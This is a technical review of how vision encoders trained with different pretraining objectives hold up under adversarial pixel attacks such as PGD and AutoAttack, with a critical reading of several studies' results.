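# Adversarial robustness of vision encoders trained with different pretraining objectives

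## Encoders, training objectives and the attacks used to test them

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into numbers, called features, that other programs can use. Some encoders produce one vector (an ordered list of perhaps a thousand numbers) for the whole image, while others produce one for each small patch. Programs that name the object in a photo or search a photo library by description work from these features, as do most chatbots that accept images. To build such a chatbot, developers connect an existing encoder to an existing language model. Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too*, describe systems in which only a small adapter between the two is trained. A flaw in one popular encoder can therefore affect many products.

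Networks that classify clean photographs well often misclassify them after someone changes the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, and they call a model adversarially robust to the degree that it resists such changes. The best-known remedy is adversarial training, in which the model trains on attacked images. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that this takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. Most widely used encoders had standard training, which uses no attacked images. They differ in their pretraining objective, the quantity that training optimises before anyone adapts the network to a task, which raises the question of whether any of these objectives produces robustness as a side effect.

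### Seven pretraining objectives

The oldest training method uses labeled images. The network gives each class a score z, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the loss for an image of class y is the cross-entropy, −log p(y). The loss is near zero when the correct class gets almost all the probability and large when it gets little. ImageNet-1K, the usual dataset for both training and testing, has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Removing the final scoring layer turns the classifier into an encoder that outputs the features that layer used as input.

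Contrastive image-text training replaces labels with captions from the web. CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, is the standard example. An image encoder and a text encoder each produce a vector of length one for every item in a batch of N pairs. Write s(i, j) for the dot product of image i with caption j, divided by a learned constant, the temperature. The loss for image i is

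−log [ exp s(i, i) / Σⱼ exp s(i, j) ],

and the full loss averages this with its mirror image, in which each caption has to find its picture. This is cross-entropy again, with the captions in the batch standing in for classes, and CLIP's batches held 32,768 of them. The SigLIP encoders, introduced in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023), drop the contest among captions and treat every image-caption combination as a separate yes-or-no question. The loss for each combination is −log σ(±s), where σ squashes a score into a probability and the sign is plus for true pairs and minus for false ones (SigLIP also adds a learned offset to s).

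Captioning is a more demanding objective than matching images to text, because the encoder feeds a text decoder that has to write the caption. The loss is −Σₖ log p(wordₖ | earlier words, image). Radford and colleagues tried this first but abandoned it because the model learned to recognise ImageNet classes far more slowly than the contrastive version. Tschannen and colleagues later compared captioning with a CLIP-style model, matching training data, compute and model size. Their captioning encoders were about as good at classification and better at captioning and reading text in images. Their variant CapPa trains the decoder to predict the whole caption at once in 75% of training steps. In those steps the decoder cannot see earlier words, so it has to rely on the image.

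The other four objectives don't require text. DINO and DINOv2 use self-distillation, in which a student network and a teacher network receive different crops of the same image. Each outputs a probability distribution over a set of arbitrary categories, and the loss is −Σₖ qₖ log pₖ, where q is the teacher's distribution and p is the student's. The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student. After each step, its weights become β times their old value plus (1 − β) times the student's weights, with β close to 1.

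Contrastive self-supervised methods such as SimCLR and MoCo v3 use the CLIP loss but replace the caption with a second view of the same image. Random cropping and colour changes produce the two views, and the other images in the batch serve as negative examples. MoCo v3 also uses a slowly updated copy of the encoder to encode one of the views in each comparison.

Masked-image training hides a large share of an image's patches and trains the network to fill them in. MAE hides three quarters of the patches, and its loss is the mean squared error of the predicted pixel values on the hidden patches. BEiT first converts every patch into an entry from a fixed visual vocabulary, and its loss is the cross-entropy of the network's predictions of the entries for the hidden patches.

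Diffusion models learn to generate images. Training adds random noise n of varying strength to an image and minimizes ‖n − n̂‖², the squared error of the network's prediction n̂ of that noise. Running the trained network repeatedly, starting from pure noise, produces an image. Its inner activations also work as features, although it was not designed as an encoder. It can also classify an image by testing which class label, given as input, makes its noise prediction most accurate.

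Released encoders often combine several objectives. *SigLIP 2* (2025) combines the sigmoid image-text loss with captioning, and adds self-distillation and masked prediction during the last 20% of training. Training data also varies along with the objective. CLIP was trained on about 300 times as many images as ImageNet-1K contains. A difference in robustness between two released encoders could therefore come from the objective, the data or the architecture.

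### How an attack works

A threat model states what an attacker knows and what the attacker may change. The usual one for encoders is white-box, meaning that the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients through them, and it limits the change to each pixel value separately. For an image x of class y and a model with loss L, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ that solves

maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i,

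where x + δ must remain a valid image. The number ε is the budget, and mathematicians call a limit of this kind an ℓ∞ bound. Strictly, as Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define it, any point within the budget that the model misclassifies is an adversarial example. Maximising the loss is the way to find one.

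A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three per pixel, and an 8-bit file stores each as a whole number from 0 to 255. Attack code rescales these values to run from 0 to 1, so budgets (ε) are written as fractions with a denominator of 255. At ε = 1/255, each stored value may rise by one, fall by one or stay the same. At ε = 4/255, a value of 100 may end up anywhere from 96 to 104. Either change is hard to see, but the attacker chooses all 150,528 changes together. Some experiments also use budgets under 1/255, which are mathematically valid, although an 8-bit file could not store the result.

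The workhorse attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard tool. One step is

x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇L) ).

Suppose PGD is applied to an image containing a pixel value of 100, with a budget ε of 4/255 and a step size α of 1/255. At each step, the attacker runs the current image through the model, computes the loss and works backwards to the gradient ∇L, whose sign gives the direction that raises the loss for each pixel value. If the sign is positive for this pixel, 100 becomes 101, and all the other values also take one step up or down. The projection Π then returns any value outside the budget to its edge. After four steps in the same direction the pixel is at 104. A fifth would make it 105, so the projection returns it to 104. The attacker recomputes the gradient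 each time because a direction that raised the loss at the original image may no longer do so a few steps away. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, takes a single step of size ε. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) attributes PGD's greater strength to its many small steps and its random starting points.

To test how close PGD gets to the true worst case, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and the researchers conjectured that a model able to resist PGD would resist any attack that relies on gradients alone. They also formulated adversarial training as finding the weights that minimise the average worst-case loss, using PGD during training to find the worst case for each image.

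The conjecture needs gradients that carry information, and they sometimes don't. Croce and Hein show how this happens with cross-entropy, whose gradient is

−(1 − p(y)) ∇z(y) + Σ p(i) ∇z(i),

with the sum running over the wrong classes i. Suppose a model is extremely confident and gives the right class a probability of almost exactly 1. Both terms shrink towards zero, the computer rounds them to zero, and PGD has nowhere to go. Anyone can produce this effect by multiplying all the class scores by a large constant, which leaves every decision of the classifier unchanged. Croce and Hein ran the reverse experiment on a published defence for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes. With the scores as published, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and 100 steps of PGD achieved little. Dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make the attack work and to bring the measured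 robustness down sharply. The name for this is gradient masking: the model looks robust because the attack is blind, while the adversarial examples are still there.

AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. The first is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, starting at twice the perturbation budget and halving it when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss. The second uses the same method with a different loss, the gap between the right class's score and a rival's, divided by a spread among the top scores so that multiplying all the scores by a constant does not change the loss. It targets nine rival classes in turn. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's decision. The fourth, Square Attack, tries up to 5,000 altered images without using gradients, so masking gradients gives no protection against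 it. Each attack runs only on images on which the earlier attacks failed.

The choice of loss mattered more than the self-adjusting step size. Across 43 models, average accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed-step PGD with cross-entropy, 54.00% under the self-adjusting version with the same loss, and 48.53% when that version used the new loss. When Croce and Hein ran the whole ensemble on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, it found lower accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%.

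Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Images it already got wrong count as failures, so robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, the accuracy on unperturbed images. Finding its true value would require checking every permitted perturbation. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench*, a public benchmark for robust classifiers, that this is computationally intractable in general, so any attack gives only an upper bound. AutoAttack's bound is usually good, but it can be too high. One CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard scores 75.28% under AutoAttack and 73.10% under an attack that researchers adapted to its design. The benchmark also excludes models that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation at test time, since standard attacks tend to overestimate their robustness.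 Diffusion models used as classifiers typically draw random noise for every decision, which is a reason to trust their scores less than the others.

### Four ways to test an encoder

All of this assumes a classifier, but an encoder only outputs features, which are neither right nor wrong. Turning them into an answer requires an added component, and the choice of component has a large effect on accuracy even before any attack. Tschannen and colleagues tested one base-size CapPa encoder on ImageNet with its weights frozen. It reached 59.1% with a linear classifier trained on ten labelled images per class, about 70% when they trained a text encoder to match its features, and 81.3% with a small transformer trained on top.

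A linear probe is the simplest classifier to attach to an encoder. The encoder stays frozen, and a single layer trained on labelled images computes each class score as a weighted sum of the features. The attacker computes gradients through both the layer and the encoder, back to the pixels. Because the probe adds so little, its robust accuracy is a fairly direct measure of what the encoder learned in pretraining, although the score will be lower if the features contain class distinctions that a linear layer can't pick up.

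Fine-tuning continues to train the encoder's weights on the task. It usually gives the best clean accuracy and resembles how many people deploy these models. However, it complicates a comparison of pretraining objectives because the attacked network is no longer the one that pretraining produced. A long supervised fine-tuning run may overwrite whatever the objective contributed.

Zero-shot classification needs no training on the task. CLIP's text encoder turns a description of each class into a vector, and the predicted class is the one whose vector is closest to the image vector. With this method, Radford and colleagues matched the original supervised ResNet-50 on ImageNet without using any ImageNet training images. The attacker changes only the image. The test requires a text encoder matched to the image encoder, so it can't be applied to DINO or MAE unless someone trains a text encoder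 to fit them.

The remaining option is a feature attack, which maximises ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖, the distance between the encoder's raw outputs on the altered and clean images. The attack needs no labels and no task, so it suits someone who knows which encoder a product contains but not what the product does with it. It has to start from a random point because the squared distance is at its minimum when δ is zero, so the gradient there is also zero. However, distances are hard to compare between encoders whose features differ in scale, and a large change in the features might leave every decision intact if it runs in a direction that doesn't affect the later layers' output. The test method can change which pretraining objective appears more robust, so a robustness figure for an encoder means little unless the method is also reported.

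### What counts as robust

In this literature, "robust" can also describe a model that stays accurate under changes nobody chose in order to fool it, such as a shift from photographs to sketches or a different source of images. Radford and colleagues use the word this way when they report that zero-shot CLIP is much more robust than supervised ImageNet models of equal accuracy, and "robust visual features" in the title of the DINOv2 paper has the same meaning. Tests for blur, noise and bad weather also measure this kind of robustness, by averaging accuracy over a fixed list of corruptions. An adversarial attack instead searches for the perturbation that does the most damage to a particular model on a particular image.

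Robustness to changes such as fog or sketch-style images is not evidence of robustness to adversarial attacks, or vice versa. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) tested 55 ImageNet models on both. Adversarial training made ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network, much more resistant to attack but lowered its average score on ten datasets, most of them testing natural changes, from 51.0% to 44.4%. MAE pretraining raised a base-size vision transformer's average on the same datasets from 35.8% to 48.1% but, if anything, made it easier to attack.

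A sensible standard for worst-case robustness is that a model should still classify a substantial share of images correctly at a budget such as 4/255, under AutoAttack or another attack that is equally hard to withstand by luck. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) calls that budget the most common setup for ImageNet models, and RobustBench uses it too. Existing training methods can meet this standard. The best adversarially trained models of Liu and colleagues kept 60.1% and 62.3% accuracy, figures that Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) confirmed on the same 1,000 images in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. Wang and colleagues have since reached 71.0% with far more data. A sample of 1,000 images has a margin of error of about three points either way, so "about 60%" is precise enough for the standard. This is higher than adversarial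 training typically achieves, as the 30 ImageNet models that Bunzel (2026) took from RobustBench in *VanillaBench* average 46.69%.

An encoder with standard training would be interesting even if it reached only 20% or 30% accuracy at 4/255, rather than 60%. An accuracy of 1% would not be substantial, even though it is ten times what random guessing achieves on 1,000 classes.

The standard is deliberately narrow. Croce and colleagues describe robustness to small pixel changes as necessary but not sufficient, and a model can pass at 4/255 but still classify images in ways people would not. For example, Reznik and colleagues generated images on which pairs of adversarially trained classifiers disagreed, and asked people to choose between the two answers. On the images from its own pairings, each classifier matched the human choice about half the time, which is chance level, while the majority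 choice of other people matched it about 86% of the time.

If two encoders both fall to zero accuracy at 4/255, a test at 1/255 or below may still show that one fails at a larger budget than the other, which can be evidence about the effect of their training objectives. But an encoder that keeps 40% accuracy at 0.25/255 and none at 4/255 is only less fragile than the other, since an attacker using the larger budget would defeat both.

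## Controlled comparisons of self-supervised and supervised training

A controlled comparison keeps the architecture and training images fixed to isolate the effect of the pretraining objective. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compares eight encoders that use ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 23.5 million parameters. All eight learned from the same ImageNet images, but only the stock supervised model from the PyTorch library used the labels.

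The other seven were released self-supervised encoders, among them SimCLR, MoCo v3 and DINO. BYOL has a student and a teacher like DINO's, but the student predicts the teacher's features directly, without categories. SwAV groups images into clusters and trains the network to predict one view's cluster from another view. Barlow Twins and VICReg make the features of two views similar while keeping the individual features uncorrelated, so that the network can't minimize the loss by giving every image the same output.

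The researchers ran 34 attacks on each encoder, which stayed frozen under a linear classifier. Eighteen of the attacks compute a separate perturbation for each image. The other 16 are universal, which means they add one fixed pattern to all images. For PGD and the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the budgets were 0.25/255 and 1/255. (The paper's supplement prints 0.25 and 1 without a unit, but the results make sense only if the unit is 1/255.) The table shows accuracy in per cent, and the last two columns are for PGD with 40 steps.

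| Training method | Clean | All 34 attacks, average | 18 per-image attacks, average | PGD at 0.25/255 | PGD at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 74.6 | 40.5 | 34.0 | 42.6 | 0.8 |
| BYOL | 74.6 | 38.9 | 32.9 | 39.8 | 0.5 |
| VICReg | 71.3 | 37.0 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 1.2 |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2 | 36.5 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 1.2 |
| Supervised | 76.1 | 34.5 | 31.4 | 35.4 | 0.3 |
| DINO | 75.3 | 34.2 | 27.3 | 25.9 | 0.1 |
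| SwAV | 75.3 | 32.6 | 27.9 | 26.7 | 0.1 |
| SimCLR | 68.9 | 32.1 | 26.6 | 26.8 | 0.2 |

### Is self-supervision consistently more robust?

Çağatan and colleagues write that self-supervised models are "consistently" more robust than supervised ones on ImageNet. Their results don't support this, since DINO, SwAV and SimCLR all have lower average accuracy under attack than the supervised encoder. The researchers mostly judge robustness by the relative drop, which is the share of clean accuracy that the attacks remove. This measure can make a weak model look robust. SimCLR has the lowest accuracy of the eight encoders both with and without attacks, yet its drop is 53%, smaller than the supervised encoder's 55%. Even by this measure, DINO only ties with the supervised encoder, and SwAV does worse, at 57%.

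On the 18 per-image attacks alone, the three trail the supervised encoder by 3.5 to 4.8 points, and their relative drops are also larger. DINO outperforms the supervised encoder only on the universal attacks, where it averages 41.9% against 38.0%. Universal perturbations are a practical threat because an attacker can prepare one in advance, but they are a poor guide to the worst case because the pattern isn't tailored to each image.

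The number of methods that beat supervised training may also be smaller than it looks. Barlow Twins and VICReg differ by 0.05 points or less on 16 of the 18 per-image results, and their clean accuracies on two other datasets, of flowers and pets, match to two decimal places. Separately trained networks are unlikely to agree this closely, so the researchers may have tested one encoder twice by mistake.

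A bigger problem is that an average over attacks doesn't measure robust accuracy. An image classified correctly under 33 of the 34 attacks counts as 97% correct in the average, but as a failure under the usual definition of robust accuracy. Many of the attacks are also very weak. One changes a single pixel and leaves every encoder with at least 66% accuracy. Another, TAP, which was designed to transfer between models, lowered SwAV's accuracy only from 75.27% to 75.05%.

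The strong attacks reduce accuracy to nearly zero. At 1/255, a quarter of the usual budget for ImageNet, PGD with 40 steps leaves every encoder with between 0.14% and 1.2% accuracy. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that works instead of staying within a fixed budget, leaves at most 0.19%, and a related attack called EADEN leaves zero for all eight. These two attacks may need larger changes than PGD does, so their scores aren't directly comparable with it, but the PGD results alone show that none of the eight encoders is robust in any practical sense.

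The encoders fail at different perturbation budgets. At 0.25/255, accuracy ranges from 25.9% to 42.6%, a large spread for networks with the same architecture and training images. The family of the objective doesn't explain the order. MoCo v3 and SimCLR are 16 points apart although they minimise the same kind of contrastive loss, which also counts against an earlier theory that contrastive training itself makes features fragile. Mehlman and Narayanan (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning Features*, even found contrastive features more resistant than supervised ones. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), a survey of released models, gives weak evidence of the same difference, with wide overlap between the groups.

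### How much the training recipe matters

Even when the architecture and images are the same, most of the training recipe can vary. Methods differ in the number of epochs (passes through the training set), the image distortions, the batch size, and the heads, which are small temporary networks placed on top of the encoder during pretraining. Çağatan and colleagues used released encoders, so they couldn't equalise these choices. However, some methods have several released versions, which give an idea of how much the choices matter.

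MoCo has three versions, all contrastive. MoCo v1 compares each image with a stored queue of earlier ones. MoCo v2 adds stronger distortions and a projection head, which transforms the features before they enter the loss. MoCo v3 drops the queue, uses larger batches and adds a prediction head. Average accuracy under attack rises from 17.4% in v1 to 32.4% in v2 and 40.5% in v3. Under PGD at 0.25/255, it rises from 18.0% to 24.1% to 42.6%, a wider range than across the eight encoders in the table. Clean accuracy also rises, from 60.6% to 74.6%, but this explains only part of the gain under attack.

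The researchers credit the two heads and the momentum encoder, a slowly updated copy of the encoder. The heads are a plausible cause, but each was introduced with other changes. The momentum explanation doesn't fit the data, because MoCo v1 already had a momentum encoder and is the most fragile of the three. DINO's teacher is also a momentum encoder, and the DINO ResNet did worst of the eight encoders at 0.25/255.

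BYOL allows a narrower test because it has versions that differ in their distortions or batch size. Under attack at 0.25/255, standard BYOL has 39.8% accuracy. A version trained with only cropping and colour changes has 30.9%, and one trained without colour distortion has 25.8%. Batch sizes of 128 and 512 give 35.5% and 37.7%. Çağatan and colleagues conclude from average relative drops that both factors have limited impact on per-image attacks. But under this one attack, removing colour distortion lowers BYOL's accuracy by 14 points, which equals the gap between BYOL and DINO. Some of that drop reflects lower clean accuracy, which also falls by 11 points.

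Longer training helps a little at the smallest perturbation budget, 0.25/255. MoCo v3's accuracy rises from 38.1% at 100 epochs to 42.6% at 1,000, and SwAV's rises from 19.1% at 100 epochs to 26.7% at 800. At 1/255 the trend reverses, and MoCo v3's accuracy falls from 1.8% to 0.8%.

Training length matters for the main comparison because self-supervised encoders usually train for longer than supervised ones. After 100 epochs, MoCo v3 averages 35.7% over all 34 attacks, which reduces its lead over the supervised encoder from 6.0 points to 1.2. The lead shrinks less relative to clean accuracy, which is also lower after the shorter run. The main comparison can therefore show that encoders with the same architecture and training images fail at different attack budgets, but it can't show that the loss function causes the difference. Most methods also have only one released encoder, so the comparison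 can't show how much two runs of the same method would differ.

### The ranking reverses in vision transformers

Among the ResNets, MoCo v3 beats DINO by almost 17 points at 0.25/255, but the order reverses in their released vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. In the small transformer, which is about the same size as a ResNet-50, DINO keeps 51.0% and MoCo v3 keeps 33.5%. In the base transformer, which has about four times as many parameters, DINO keeps 57.9% and MoCo v3 keeps 45.1%. At these budgets, then, which of the two objectives is more robust depends on the architecture.

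The base-size DINO transformer also has the best ImageNet result in the study at 1/255, with 8.4% accuracy after 40 steps of PGD. The small one scored 3.8% after 40 steps and 0% in a 20-step run at the same budget, and the lower figure is the better measure of its robustness.

The averages over all attacks are even less useful for the transformers than for the ResNets, because Çağatan and colleagues had to adapt several universal attacks to the transformer architecture. One of these, FFF, leaves every transformer within a percentage point of its clean accuracy, whereas one variant of FFF cut the DINO ResNet's accuracy to 16%. In the accepted version of the paper, Çağatan and colleagues also mention testing DINOv2 and MAE, which they found neither consistently strong nor consistently weak.

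An earlier study, *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO* (Rando, Naimi and colleagues, 2022), compared two DINO transformers with a supervised base-size transformer and a supervised ResNet-50 on 3,000 ImageNet images. Under PGD with a budget of 0.001 (about 0.26/255), the base-size DINO encoder kept 56.8% accuracy and the supervised transformer 47.7%. At a budget of 0.03 (nearly 8/255), their accuracy fell to 0.0% and 0.7%, respectively.

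The researchers concluded that there was no significant difference between the two encoders. That is fair for the larger budget, where both fail, but the nine-point gap at the smaller budget is too large to be chance with 3,000 images. The gap may be due to different training images rather than the objective, since the researchers don't report which images the supervised transformer was trained on.

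The two studies report similar results for DINO's base-size transformer, 56.8% and 57.9% at almost the same budget. Their results for the supervised ResNet-50 differ more, with 43.9% in 2022 and 35.4% in 2025. It is unclear whether the weights or the attack settings differed. At 43.9%, the supervised encoder would have beaten all seven self-supervised ResNets, so a ranking that relies on one supervised baseline is shaky.

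Rando and colleagues also tested whether images altered to fool one encoder would fool another. With a perturbation budget of 0.03, images crafted against the base-size DINO transformer left the small DINO transformer with 5.2% accuracy and the supervised base-size transformer with 31.4%. In this comparison, the attack transferred better to the encoder with the same objective than to the one of the same size. The objective evidently influences which perturbations work, though it doesn't stop an attacker from finding one.

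### Other datasets and other tasks

An encoder's weaknesses mostly carry over to new datasets if it stays frozen. Çağatan and colleagues trained linear probes on nine more datasets, including photographs of aircraft, cars, food and pets. The average relative drop in accuracy on these datasets correlates at 0.94 with the drop on ImageNet. On these datasets the supervised encoder comes last, with an average accuracy under attack of 31.2%, compared with 40.3% for MoCo v3. Its features also transfer less well without an attack, with a clean accuracy of 74.6%, compared with 80.5% for MoCo v3.

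The ranking of the encoders varies by dataset. Under PGD at 0.25/255, the supervised encoder has the highest accuracy of the eight on CIFAR-10, at 36.5%, but the lowest on aircraft, at 1.6%, compared with 11.1% for MoCo v3. At 1/255, the highest accuracy after 40 steps of PGD on any of the nine datasets is 14.8%, by MoCo v3 on the object photographs of Caltech-101. The Carlini-Wagner attack reduces that encoder's accuracy to 0.8%.

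Fine-tuning removes most of the differences. The supervised encoder then averages 47.6% under attack, and the self-supervised ones range from 45.4% to 51.7%. The rank correlation with the drops on ImageNet falls to 0.12 for per-image attacks but stays at 0.88 for universal attacks. The researchers infer that fine-tuning changes how an encoder responds to per-image attacks but leaves its weaknesses to universal patterns largely intact.

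This distinction would be interesting, but it rests on averages that readers can't check. All nine fine-tuning tables in the supplement repeat the same per-image results, which come from the linear probe on aircraft, so they don't show how the fine-tuned encoders performed under any strong attack.

The advantage of self-supervision also fades outside classification. For segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel, the researchers attached a standard segmentation network to the frozen encoders and measured the overlap between predicted and true regions on a scale from 0 to 100. On Pascal VOC photographs, the attacks reduced average overlap from 74–78 to 16–21, and the strongest attack reduced it to less than 0.1 for every encoder. On street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, the supervised encoder had the third-best average of the eight encoders.

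Çağatan and colleagues take the uniform collapse as a sign that the attacks exploit the segmentation layers more than the encoder. Alternatively, the attacks may be strong enough to defeat all of these encoders, as PGD at 1/255 is in classification.

The encoders rank differently again on object detection. When the researchers attacked person detectors built on the frozen encoders, VICReg lost 84% of its score, although it had been near the top on ImageNet, while DINO and Barlow Twins lost 75%. On COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, the supervised encoder did worst, losing 67% while the rest lost 50% to 60%. The detection attacks again varied widely in strength. The PGD attack left all eight person detectors with scores of at least 74, compared with about 87 on clean images.

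### Does the encoder fail, or the classifier?

A wrong answer could arise because the attack changes the features a great deal or because the classifier overreacts to a small change in them. To separate the two, Çağatan and colleagues compared the features f and class scores l of a clean image with the features f′ and scores l′ of the attacked one. They calculated a direction ratio and a magnitude ratio:

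D = mean(1 − cos(l, l′)) / mean(1 − cos(f, f′))

M = mean ‖l − l′‖ / mean ‖f − f′‖

The quantity 1 − cos is 0 when two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. If D is above 1, the attack turns the class scores further than it turns the features, so the classifier magnifies the disturbance. On CIFAR-10, SwAV has a D of 3.1 and loses 79% of its accuracy, while SimCLR has a D of 1.5 and loses 58%. A regression on D and M accounts for 56% to 85% of the variation in accuracy loss with linear probes, depending on the dataset, and 5% to 52% after fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that instability in the linear classifier is a large part of the problem.

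The evidence for this is weak. Each regression fits two predictors to eight encoders, and two random predictors would explain 29% of the variation on average. M also depends on the arbitrary scale of the class scores, since doubling them all doubles M without changing any decision. The paper's table labels high ratios as a sign that the encoder dominates, which contradicts the text and the formulas.

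The ratios also come only from FGSM at 0.25/255, and Çağatan and colleagues acknowledge that multi-step attacks might exploit the encoder differently. FGSM is also unreliable on CIFAR-10. Under FGSM, Barlow Twins keeps 33.0% accuracy at 0.25/255 but 53.8% at 1/255, while PGD at 1/255 reduces its accuracy to 0.02%. A larger budget can't make a model safer, because the attacker can still use the smaller change. FGSM's single large step evidently overshoots, so the ratios come from an attack that misses most of the adversarial examples.

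An experiment by Rando and colleagues suggests that a better classifier can't make up for a frozen encoder's vulnerability to attack. They added a network with three hidden layers to a small DINO transformer and adversarially trained only that network, on a simplified task with nine broad classes. The defense worked at very small perturbation budgets but collapsed at larger ones. Plots of the features showed that the attack had moved images into a region where the classifier could no longer separate the classes.

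A classifier trained on attacks prepared in advance seemed to do much better, averaging 87.3% across several attacks, but those attacks targeted the original, undefended classifier. In the experiment that collapsed, each attack targeted the classifier as it was being trained, which is closer to what an attacker with full access to the model would do.

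## Masked-image training and the choice of reconstruction target

Masked-image methods differ in what the network predicts for the hidden patches, such as pixel values in MAE and entries from a fixed visual vocabulary in BEiT. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this choice affects robustness. It compared five base-size vision transformers with the same architecture: one trained only with supervision, one pretrained contrastively with MoCo v3, and three pretrained on masked images with MAE, BEiT or PeCo.

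PeCo works like BEiT, but its vocabulary comes from a network trained to preserve what a patch shows rather than its exact pixels. The masked-image models were pretrained for 800 epochs. The researchers then fine-tuned the pretrained models on ImageNet for 100 epochs before attacking them. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and the PGD attack uses 20 steps.

| Pretraining | Clean | PGD at 0.5/255 | AutoAttack at 0.5/255 | PGD at 1/255 | AutoAttack at 1/255 |
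|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 83.1 | 32.1 | 7.8 | 11.9 | 0.4 |
| Supervised | 81.8 | 26.2 | 6.1 | 8.8 | 0.1 |
| BEiT | 83.2 | 25.0 | 4.5 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| PeCo | 84.5 | 31.2 | 3.9 | 13.1 | 0.1 |
| MAE | 83.6 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |

MAE does worst under every attack, although its clean accuracy is higher than the supervised model's. The Carlini-Wagner attack leaves MAE with 5.9% accuracy and the other four models with 18.6% to 25.2%. MAE also does worst when the attack budget limits the total size of the change instead of the change to each pixel. Under that limit, AutoAttack leaves MAE with 5.9% accuracy, the supervised model with 13.7% and MoCo v3 with 20.9%. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that MAE pretraining, if anything, made a transformer easier to attack, though MAE scores much higher on another benchmark.

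The order of the other four models varies more with the attack. At 0.5/255, PeCo beats the supervised model by 5 points under PGD but trails it by 2 under AutoAttack. BEiT trails the supervised model under AutoAttack in the table but beats it when the budget limits the total change to the image, scoring 19.2%.

PGD also exaggerates the differences between models. At 0.5/255, AutoAttack leaves every model with less than a quarter of the accuracy that PGD does, so most of the images that withstood PGD had adversarial examples that PGD missed. The gap between MAE and the supervised model shrinks from 12 points under PGD to 4.5 under AutoAttack. At 1/255, no model keeps more than 0.4% accuracy under AutoAttack. The prediction target affects how large a change is needed to fool the model, but none of the targets makes it robust.

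### Why predicting pixels might make a model fragile

A sum of wave patterns of different frequencies can represent any image. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and shading, while high frequencies carry edges, texture and noise. Huang and colleagues argue that pixel prediction makes an encoder depend too much on the medium and high frequencies.

One argument is that MAE's loss counts every pixel error, even in grass texture or camera noise, so training rewards an encoder for keeping track of such detail. BEiT's loss depends only on which vocabulary entry fits a hidden patch. Patches that differ slightly in texture can share an entry, so training rewards the encoder less for recording the difference.

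To check whether MAE depends on detail, the researchers removed it from clean ImageNet images. They converted each image to frequencies, kept only those within a certain radius of the lowest one, and converted the result back into an image. MAE was less accurate on these filtered images than the other masked-image models and the supervised model.

They also computed the gradient of the classification loss with respect to each frequency in the image. A large gradient means that a small change at that frequency has a large effect on the loss. On the resulting maps, MAE was more sensitive to medium and high frequencies than the other models were.

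Huang and colleagues describe adversarial perturbations of natural images as generally medium- and high-frequency signals, which would hurt MAE most because of this sensitivity. They add that this depends on the dataset.

*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) found that adversarial perturbations are not confined to one part of the frequency spectrum. High frequencies mattered most in attacks on ordinary models trained on CIFAR-10, while lower-middle frequencies mattered most on ImageNet, even without adversarial training. Most of the experiments used a small convolutional network, so they don't establish whether the same is true of transformers.

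*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) finds that the frequencies in a perturbation depend on the model as well as the dataset, which could reconcile the two accounts. A gradient-based attack will concentrate the perturbation at the frequencies to which the model is sensitive, and for MAE these may well be higher than for other models.

In most photographs, fine texture has much weaker contrast than large shapes, but a limit on each pixel's change lets an attacker draw a fine pattern just as strongly as a broad one. A small perturbation can therefore easily overwhelm the signal used by a model that relies on texture. This explanation doesn't require perturbations to be high-frequency in general.

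### Does the pixel target cause the weakness?

The evidence that MAE depends more on fine detail is fairly good. *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park et al., 2023) compared SimMIM, another masked-image method that predicts pixels, with MoCo v3 in a base-size transformer and found the same tendency. SimMIM's features contained more high-frequency information, and high-frequency random noise lowered its accuracy much more. This test doesn't depend on gradients, although random noise isn't an attack.

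The gradient maps provide less new evidence than they appear to, because converting an image to frequencies only changes its coordinates. The maps contain the same gradients that PGD uses, arranged differently. They show where in the spectrum MAE is vulnerable, but not that pixel prediction caused the vulnerability.

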